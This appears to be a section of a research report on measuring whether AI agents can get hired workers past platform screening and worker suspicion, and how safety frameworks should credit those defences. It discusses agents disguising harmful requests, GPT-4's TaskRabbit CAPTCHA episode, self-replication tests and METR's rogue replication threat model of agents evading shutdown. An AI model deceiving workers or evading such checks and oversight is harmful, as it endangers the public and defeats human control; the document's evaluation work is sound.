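A proxy that is too innocent makes workers look less observant and the agent more dangerous than they are, while one that is too suspicious could make a dangerous agent look safe.

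### People who expect a test

Participants who expect a test are usually warier than ordinary workers. *Creative Persuasion* cites evidence that people raise more false alarms when they know a study is about phishing. Its researchers told 340 Mechanical Turk workers that the study was about how people manage email, and asked them to sort 20 messages for a fictional office manager. Half of the messages were phishing, though, which may have revealed the study's purpose.

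*The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists its similar half-and-half split between legitimate and fraudulent emails as a limitation, because most people receive far more legitimate ones. Its participants also knew the aim of the experiment, worked in a laboratory and had unlimited time. *Real or bogus* tested university staff alongside a security education programme and warns that the staff may have been more cautious than usual.

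Taking part in a study can also make people less careful. The consent form in Christin and colleagues' experiment probably reassured some of the people who ran an unknown program. An evaluator can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

It helps to hide one test request among many ordinary ones, and to ask participants what they suspected before telling them the truth. In the WhatsApp study, 20 of the 22 volunteers identified the AI once they knew that one of their partners was an AI, even though it had fooled nearly all of them during the week. If the researchers had relied on that answer, they would have concluded that people are good at spotting AI.

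### What to record

A single success rate hides where the requests failed. An evaluator needs a count at each link of the chain, including how many requests reached that link:

| Link | What to record |
|---|---|
| The agent specifies the task | Drafts, help from researchers, and refusals by the model that researchers overrode |
| The posting passes screening | Postings submitted and blocked, reasons for each block, and rewrites |
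| A worker accepts | Workers approached, pay offered, questions asked, the agent's answers, and refusals |
| The worker completes it without stopping or reporting | Completions, abandoned tasks, and the time and recipient of each report |
| The agent verifies the result | Bad work accepted and good work rejected |

Across the whole chain, an evaluation can also record how many retries the agent was allowed and how long each question, refusal or review delayed it. In the TaskRabbit test, a slow answer was enough to make the agent fail.

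It is especially easy to forget to record how many workers the agent approached. If ten people complete a task, the completion rate is about 83% if the agent asked 12 people, but only 2.5% if it asked 400. On a site where workers browse postings, evaluators should also count everyone who opened the posting but didn't take the task.

### How many trials are enough?

If no one flags a request in a small test, the true flag rate could still be quite high. With a flag rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

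(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Even at 30, it gives 10%, close to the exact answer of 9.5%.

| Trials with no flags | Highest plausible flag rate | Chance that forty errands all pass at that rate |
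|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 89% |

The last column assumes that each errand carries the same independent risk. Under that assumption, 30 trials with no flags are consistent with both a 40-errand plan that is sure to succeed and one that is almost sure to fail.

By the same rule, workers who flag all 30 requests might still miss 10% of such requests in the long run. At that miss rate, an agent with three independent attempts would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through.

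Measuring false positive rates also requires large samples. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to screen emails. It caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With only 18 legitimate emails, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 15%.

Measuring suspicion and screening requires independent trials with many postings as well as many workers. If 30 workers read the same posting, the evaluator has tested only one example of the agent's writing.

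### How evaluators have handled people so far

Existing evaluations mostly measure the agent and keep other people out. In the 2023 METR report by Kinniment and colleagues, overseers could intercept messages, override refusals and correct faults in the tools. They were told not to continue a run if the agent was about to interact with someone who hadn't consented.

The target of the phishing task was a real student who had volunteered, but an overseer would have answered on the student's behalf. One agent copied Harvard's login page so poorly that the run could not get full marks under the grading rules, whatever happened next. This is a sensible way to grade an agent, but it uses a rule about quality in place of the student's own suspicion.

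The dog-counting task gave agents a chance to hire help. All four agents failed the task, and the published summaries of their attempts don't mention any of them trying to hire a person. The report therefore contains no data on how workers would have responded.

RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Some of its tasks involve passing know-your-customer checks, which financial services use to confirm who their customers are. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

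The institute warns that the tasks are simplified and that a model in the real world would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. A model that passes a simplified identity check can produce what the check requires, but it might still not satisfy a bank's fraud team.

Newer tests do include hired labour. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' experiments grew from a vending machine into AI-run stores and cafés within about a year. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café there, although it had no stove. When staff objected, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

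The baristas' objections show that employees will correct an AI manager that makes an obvious mistake, but not whether they would notice a harmful request. The most useful step Andon Labs took to measure suspicion was to phone Vadim after the gym job, which revealed that he had recognised the AI. Any evaluator could easily add such a call.

Evaluators also need technical barriers between the agent and outsiders. Without them, a test can reach people it was not meant to involve, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident.

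### A sample protocol

A practical test could use consenting participants and a real platform's screening software. The evaluator would set up a small marketplace and hire people for two weeks of ordinary online errands. The consent form would say that requesters may be people or software, and that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Each participant would get about twenty errands, one of which would be a test.

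The test errands fall into four groups, and participants are assigned to one at random:

| | Innocent goal | Suspicious goal |
|---|---|---|
| **A person writes the request** | Find out a library's opening hours | Also find out when the last employee leaves |
| **An AI agent writes the request** | Find out a library's opening hours | Also find out when the last employee leaves |

The human writers and the agent get the same instructions, budget and number of retries. They can word the request however they like, answer workers' questions and raise the pay up to a limit. Researchers answer the phone, so no real library is involved. The evaluator should use at least twenty pairs of goals like this one, because workers may react unusually to any single pair.

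The platform's software screens every request, but participating workers also see the requests it would have blocked. This shows whether workers catch what the software misses. If workers and the software each catch half of the suspicious requests, a quarter get past both when their detections are independent, but half do when they catch the same requests.

Participants can decline an errand, ask a question or press a report button. They should believe that they will lose the fee if they decline, as they would in a normal job, and the researchers should pay them anyway at the end. Someone may also call the police about a planned burglary, so the researchers should warn the police in advance and watch for reports throughout.

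Before the debriefing, the researchers ask whether any errand seemed odd and what participants thought the study was about. They can then check whether people who guessed the purpose behaved differently.

The suspicious requests give the detection rate, and the innocent ones give the false positive rate. Comparing the two rows shows whether an agent disguises its purpose better than a person does. An extra group could see the agent's requests labeled as AI-written, to test whether disclosure makes workers more alert to harm.

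This needs far more people than the phishing experiment, which aimed to detect a large effect. To distinguish a 10% detection rate from a 15% one by the usual statistical standards, the evaluator would need about 690 people in each group, or roughly 2,800 in total. At $20 per person, that would cost about $56,000. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments had more than three times as many participants, so a large developer could run a study of this size.

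The evaluator should publish the detection rate for each request as well as the average. If workers flag 10% of the agent's requests overall but almost never flag a few of them, a capable agent could learn to write all its requests like those few.

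## Should an inability claim count on these defences?

Under the published definitions, an inability claim can't rely on workers' suspicion or platform screening, because it has to hold with every safeguard removed. In practice, developers can end up relying on both completely without realising it, because an agent that can't hire anyone during a test gets the same result as one that everybody turns down. A developer can still credit these defences in a broader estimate of risk, but how much credit to give them depends heavily on how often the agent can try again.

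### How a test can credit the defences by accident

Suppose an agent needs a photograph of a loading dock. If the evaluator gives it a browser and a code editor but no money and no account on a labour marketplace, it will fail, and the developer may record that the model can't get such photographs. That would be true of the released model only if every marketplace blocked the request or every worker refused it, however often the agent asked, and no published measurement has found rates of blocking or refusal close to that.

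Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the agent writes usable instructions 80% of the time, and 60% of its postings pass screening. Suppose also that workers accept and finish 33% of the jobs that pass without raising concerns, which is about the share of Mechanical Turk workers who copied the realistic credit card, and that the agent checks the result correctly 70% of the time.

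| How the evaluation treats hired labour | Calculation | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't hire anyone | None | 0% |
| The evaluator credits the measured defences in full | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.33 × 0.7 | 11% |
| The evaluator assumes the defences are absent | 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |

A developer who means to assume the worst but leaves out hired labour therefore reports the most optimistic of the three figures.

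This is easy to fix. A staff member can play a worker who accepts every job, which gives the 56% figure without involving strangers. The staff member should follow the agent's instructions without improving them. In the TaskRabbit test, a researcher suggested going back to the worker for the CAPTCHA, which gave GPT-4 more help than an obedient worker would have.

The evaluator also has to decide what the helper can do. If the helper is an experienced virologist who will do anything for $20, almost any model will pass. A sensible rule is to leave suspicion, screening and principled refusals out of the test, but keep ordinary prices, delays and shortages of skill. The line is blurry, since a specialist may charge a high price for dubious work partly because most specialists would refuse it.

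### What the companies' frameworks assume

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they require once a model has them. None of the capability thresholds in the current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mentions an agent that hires people. Elsewhere in the frameworks, the developers do take the outside world into account, though not consistently.

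Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to mentioning hired people, but as experts a model could replace. One of its thresholds covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one of a small number of leading specialists. A model that helped the team find and persuade such a specialist might be just as useful to them, but the threshold doesn't obviously cover it.

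The policy requires Anthropic's risk reports to estimate the absolute risk that remains after the company's own mitigations. The reports must also include any other material considerations, which could cover outside defences, but the policy gives no method for counting them. For the new-weapons threat, Anthropic promises to develop recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying plans and to share them with policymakers. A developer can help build outside defences in this way without relying on them in its safety argument.

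Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also treats ability and mitigation as separate claims. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that several kinds of catastrophic harm would probably be mitigated. This structure is also useful for hired labour, because a reader who rejects the second argument can still judge the first on its own.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the highest biological threshold if, among other possibilities, it can use tools and equipment to make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish "without human intervention". The phrase doesn't make clear which humans count. If an AI agent pays a contract laboratory to do one step, no user or OpenAI employee has intervened, but a human has done part of the work. Read literally, the phrase would put the model below the threshold because it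 needed help, even though it could buy that help at any time.

Elsewhere OpenAI does count what a model can get people to do. Its biological tests cover ordering materials over the internet, and its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help). However, long-range autonomy is only a "research category", which OpenAI studies but doesn't require the same testing for as its main risks.

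The same framework lets the company make an inability claim, arguing that a misaligned model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously. The other arguments it lists concern the model's values and obedience, oversight of its actions, and limits on what it can access, and none of them depends on someone outside the company refusing the model's requests.

OpenAI takes more account of outside defences when it decides which risks to track closely. One condition is that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so a danger that society could remedy in time may not qualify. OpenAI also tracks nuclear and radiological risks less closely, noting that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. GAO's undercover purchases don't refute this, because they involved material for a dirty bomb rather than a nuclear explosive.

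OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, partly because it thinks many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but argued that this doesn't let OpenAI "off the hook", since society couldn't cope with the most persuasive models even if it had warning. His objection matters for hired labour because an agent needs to persuade a worker who hesitates.

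Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits outside defences most openly. It recommends how strongly to guard against theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, Google argues that automated defence and "social adaptation" probably mean the benefits of stronger protection don't justify the harm to innovation. For highly manipulative models, it gives "the viability of social defenses" as a reason against very costly security. For chemical and biological weapons, it warns that some threats are hard to defend against. Google gives no figure for how well any of these defences work, so a reader can't tell how much they lowered the recommended protection.

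Google also treats a model below its thresholds as posing an acceptable risk, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute much to severe harm. This makes the accidental credit more serious, because if a test leaves out hired labour and the model fails, Google may never assess how well the outside defences work. Google does try to test models with suitable software and "other augmentations", which could include a budget for hiring people, but the framework doesn't mention one.

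The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their legal duties. This includes considering the balance between attack and defence, such as how many malicious actors might misuse a model and how capable they are. Developers therefore have a reason to discuss outside defences, but the code doesn't specify how much credit to give them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, describes when a model might count as out of control. At the highest level, the model can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". A model that such countermeasures reliably stopped would not meet that description, so the definition already gives some weight to countermeasures, whoever runs them.

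The papers on safety cases allow for outside defences, but not in the inability claim. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to describe the setting in which a model will operate and justify their assumptions about it. One such assumption could be that workers report most suspicious requests, which the developer would have to defend with evidence.

These rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it is working on a framework for its new practices.

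For some dangers, the question about inability claims no longer applies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest cybersecurity threshold, so OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks that ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* instead describes alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, all of which the company operates itself. A developer that can no longer rely on an inability claim may be more tempted to credit outside defences too.

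### The case for assuming the defences are absent

Clymer and colleagues, Goemans and colleagues, and *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* take this position when they define inability, though they discuss safeguards in general rather than hired workers. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI for a similar reason, as he is unwilling to leave a model's dangers for society to handle.

The main argument against counting on these defences is that AI developers don't control them. An AI company knows when it weakens its own monitoring, but a labour marketplace can lay off its moderators or change its screening software without telling anyone, and it may not even know that an AI company's safety argument depends on them.

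The defences can also change faster than developers update their safety arguments. Anthropic, for example, publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a developer had measured screening on the older platforms just before RentAHuman opened, its figure would have been outdated before its next report, because agents could then post tasks on RentAHuman instead.

Requesters also adapt, and an agent can pick the marketplace with the weakest checks. A developer who averages detection rates across several platforms will therefore overestimate the protection.

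These defences are also harder to count on when a model has been stolen or its weights are public, because the developer can't monitor the model, or withdraw it if the defences turn out to be worse than expected. METR's rogue replication threat model (2024) considers AI agents that spread beyond anyone's control, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. Outside defences would then be among the few left, so they would matter more, but they would also face far more attempts because thousands of copies could be posting jobs.

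Critics of this approach can object that it makes almost every capable agent look dangerous, because an agent with enough money can get a great deal done if nobody ever refuses. A threshold that every new model crosses doesn't help a developer decide which one needs more work. Keeping ordinary prices and shortages in the test only partly addresses this objection, because many harmful plans require nothing more than cheap errands.

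### The case for crediting what has been measured

Nobody seems to have published an argument for counting measured worker suspicion in an inability claim. The closest support comes from people who want to rely on society's defences more generally. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that limiting what AI can do will get harder as more developers build powerful models. They want society to prepare by making harmful uses harder, reducing their effects and repairing the damage. Google's security recommendations apply a similar idea. Zhu and Cai propose testing human involvement as a safeguard that can fail. Such tests would supply the measurements, but running them doesn't commit anyone to counting the safeguard in an inability claim.

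Cybersecurity offers a good precedent for counting these defences, because OpenAI sets its cyber thresholds by what a model can do against "hardened" targets, meaning systems with good defences. Breaking into a computer with no password is little evidence that a model is a dangerous hacker. Similarly, a model that can hire only people who never ask questions may not be dangerous in a world where most people ask them.

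But evaluators can copy a hardened computer system, attack it thousands of times and reset it after each attempt, which they can't do with a moderator or a worker. Ethical limits also prevent them from testing the requests that matter most. The precedent supports crediting a defence that evaluators can reproduce, and they can reproduce worker suspicion only for mild requests.

A developer who ignores the defences can also focus on the wrong model. Suppose model A can write and check a job 56% of the time, but its clumsy postings get past screening and workers only 20% of the time. Model B can write and check the job 50% of the time, and its smoother postings get through 72% of the time. A looks slightly more dangerous if the evaluator assumes there are no defences, but with them included, A succeeds 11% of the time and B 36%. The developer might therefore spend months restricting A and release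 B.

Assuming the outside defences are absent gives a cautious estimate of how often plans succeed, but it can understate how much difference the AI makes. This matters for misuse, where Google asks how much harm a model adds relative to a world without generative AI. Suppose a person working alone can write and check a job 20% of the time and get past the defences 10% of the time, for an overall success rate of 2%. With the AI's help, the rates are 56% and about 20%, or 11% overall. The AI then makes success 5.5 times as likely, but it appears to make success only 2.8 times as likely if the evaluator leaves out the defences.

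These are good reasons to measure the defences, but weaker reasons to use the lower figure in a safety argument. A developer can learn that model B is better than model A at getting past workers, and give model B more attention, without assuming that workers will stop model A.

### What happens when the agent tries again

In the example with invented inputs, full credit for the defences cuts the success rate from 56% to 11%. If the agent gets ten attempts, all independent, and no flag stops it, its chance of succeeding at least once is:

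1 − (1 − 0.111)^10 ≈ 69%

This is higher than 56% only because the agent has ten attempts instead of one. With ten attempts and no outside defences, the same formula gives nearly 100%. The defences still help, but far less than they do against a single attempt.

The attempts probably wouldn't be independent. The agent might be unable to judge whether a photograph of a loading dock is genuine, in which case it would make the same mistake every time. Or the screening software might detect something in the request that the agent never changes. A blocked posting might also lead the platform to close the account and look for similar accounts.

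| What happens over ten attempts, with the defences credited | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is independent and no flag stops the agent | 69% |
| Screening gives the same verdict every time | 52% |
| The agent either can or can't write the job, and can or can't check it, every time | 50% |
| Half of blocked postings end the campaign | 35% |
| Every blocked posting ends the campaign | 22% |

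Each row after the first changes one assumption. The last two rows assume that screening blocks 40% of all the agent's postings, including badly written ones, and that worker reports have no effect.

If the agent's own abilities are what stay the same, its success rate can never exceed 56%, however many times it tries. It reaches 50% after ten attempts, so by then the outside defences no longer matter much. A developer who saw only the fall in the success rate from 69% to 50% might credit the workers, when the agent's own limits explain the drop.

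If screening keeps giving the same verdict, the 52% holds only while the agent keeps sending nearly the same posting. On a site like Terac, which allows resubmission, the agent could reword the posting and get a different verdict.

Ending the campaign after any block helps much more. It cuts the agent's chance of success from 69% in the first row to 22% in the last, even though the screening software catches the same share of postings in both. A developer who wants to count screening towards an inability claim therefore needs to know what happens after a posting is flagged, not just the detection rate.

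Ten attempts may also be too few. Some errands cost only a few dollars, and an agent can keep asking. At an 11% success rate, 26 independent attempts would give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Reporting both figures

A developer could also publish two success rates, one without the defences and one that credits them. It would discount the credit, date the measurement, and withdraw the credit when conditions change. No published framework or paper appears to set out this approach for hired labour, but some existing rules contain parts of it.

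OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. For example, a justification that relied on platform screening could fail if a large marketplace with weaker checks opened. Anthropic commits to keeping its mitigations as described or reporting important changes. It couldn't promise that another company's platform would stay the same, but it could report any changes.

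There is also a precedent for letting outside conditions affect a company's safeguards. OpenAI may relax some of its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. A developer that wanted credit for worker suspicion could reasonably face the same conditions.

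The figure without the defences should decide whether the inability claim holds. In the example that figure is 56%, so the developer can't claim that the model is unable to do the task. The figure that credits the defences belongs in a separate argument about how likely harm is in practice. Otherwise, a developer could publish both figures and rely on whichever was more convenient.

The discount is needed because the measured rate probably overstates how well the defences work. Participants may be more alert than ordinary workers, and test requests may be easier to spot than real ones. Suppose the developer credits the defences with only half their measured effect, so screening stops 20% of postings instead of 40%, and workers stop about a third of the remaining jobs instead of two thirds. The agent then has a 30% chance of success on one attempt and a 97% chance of succeeding at least once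 in ten independent attempts. The choice of one half is arbitrary, but the example shows that even a moderate discount can remove nearly all the benefit when the agent can retry freely.

If the developer had set a limit in advance of a 20% chance of success, the model would have passed with the 11% figure but failed with the discounted one, even for a single attempt. The developer would then need another safeguard, such as stopping the agent from paying people or having a human approve each hire. These safeguards are easier to defend in a safety case because the developer operates them and can test them as often as it likes.

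Credit for an outside defence should lapse when any of these happens:

- The developer releases a new model, or gives the existing one better tools, more money or more accounts.
- A platform changes its screening, its staff or its policy on repeat offenders.
- Agents gain access to a marketplace that the evaluators didn't test.
- Someone reports a real case in which a harmful request got through.
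- The measurement passes a fixed age, perhaps six months.

A developer may not hear about changes at a platform in time, so it could sign an agreement that requires the platform to share its detection figures and give notice before changing its screening. This would make the defence more dependable on that platform, but an agent could still post its tasks on a site without such an agreement.

Critics might say the lower figure will attract all the attention. A press release is more likely to mention 11% than 56%, and people who repeat it may leave out the discount and expiry date. Publishing only the higher figure would avoid this, but then readers couldn't tell whether a new model had become better at getting past people. A developer could publish only the higher figure and give the lower one to outside reviewers. Anthropic already plans to show some reviewers nearly complete risk reports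 while publishing versions with sensitive details removed.

### Why each model needs a new measurement

A detection rate depends on the model making the requests as well as the people receiving them. If the next model writes more natural postings, answers questions more smoothly or chooses a more believable price, fewer people will flag its requests, and the workers' 33% completion rate in the example could rise even though the workers and the platform haven't changed.

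Suppose a new model writes jobs successfully 90% of the time, up from 80%, and checks them successfully 90% of the time, up from 70%. A developer who reused the old credit would calculate a success rate of 16%. But if the new model's postings pass screening 80% of the time and workers complete 60% of the jobs, the actual rate is 39%. The developer's estimate would include the improvement in the skills it tested but miss the larger change in how people responded.

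New models won't always be harder to detect. A model that readily admits to being an AI might make some workers more careful, and one that refuses harmful jobs might never send the request. But an inability claim can't rely on either behaviour, since a malicious user might train it away. Evaluators should measure suspicion with a version of the model that is trying to succeed, and let it choose the wording, pay and excuses.

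The old results can still be useful for comparison. If the evaluator sends the old and new models' requests to similar workers in the same week, a difference in how often workers flag them probably comes from the models. If workers now treat the old model's requests differently than they did a year ago, the workers or the platforms have probably changed. Without these comparisons, a fall in the detection rate could mean that the new model is more persuasive or that people have got used to taking jobs from AIs. A developer would respond differently to each cause, because it can restrict its own model but can't make strangers more suspicious.
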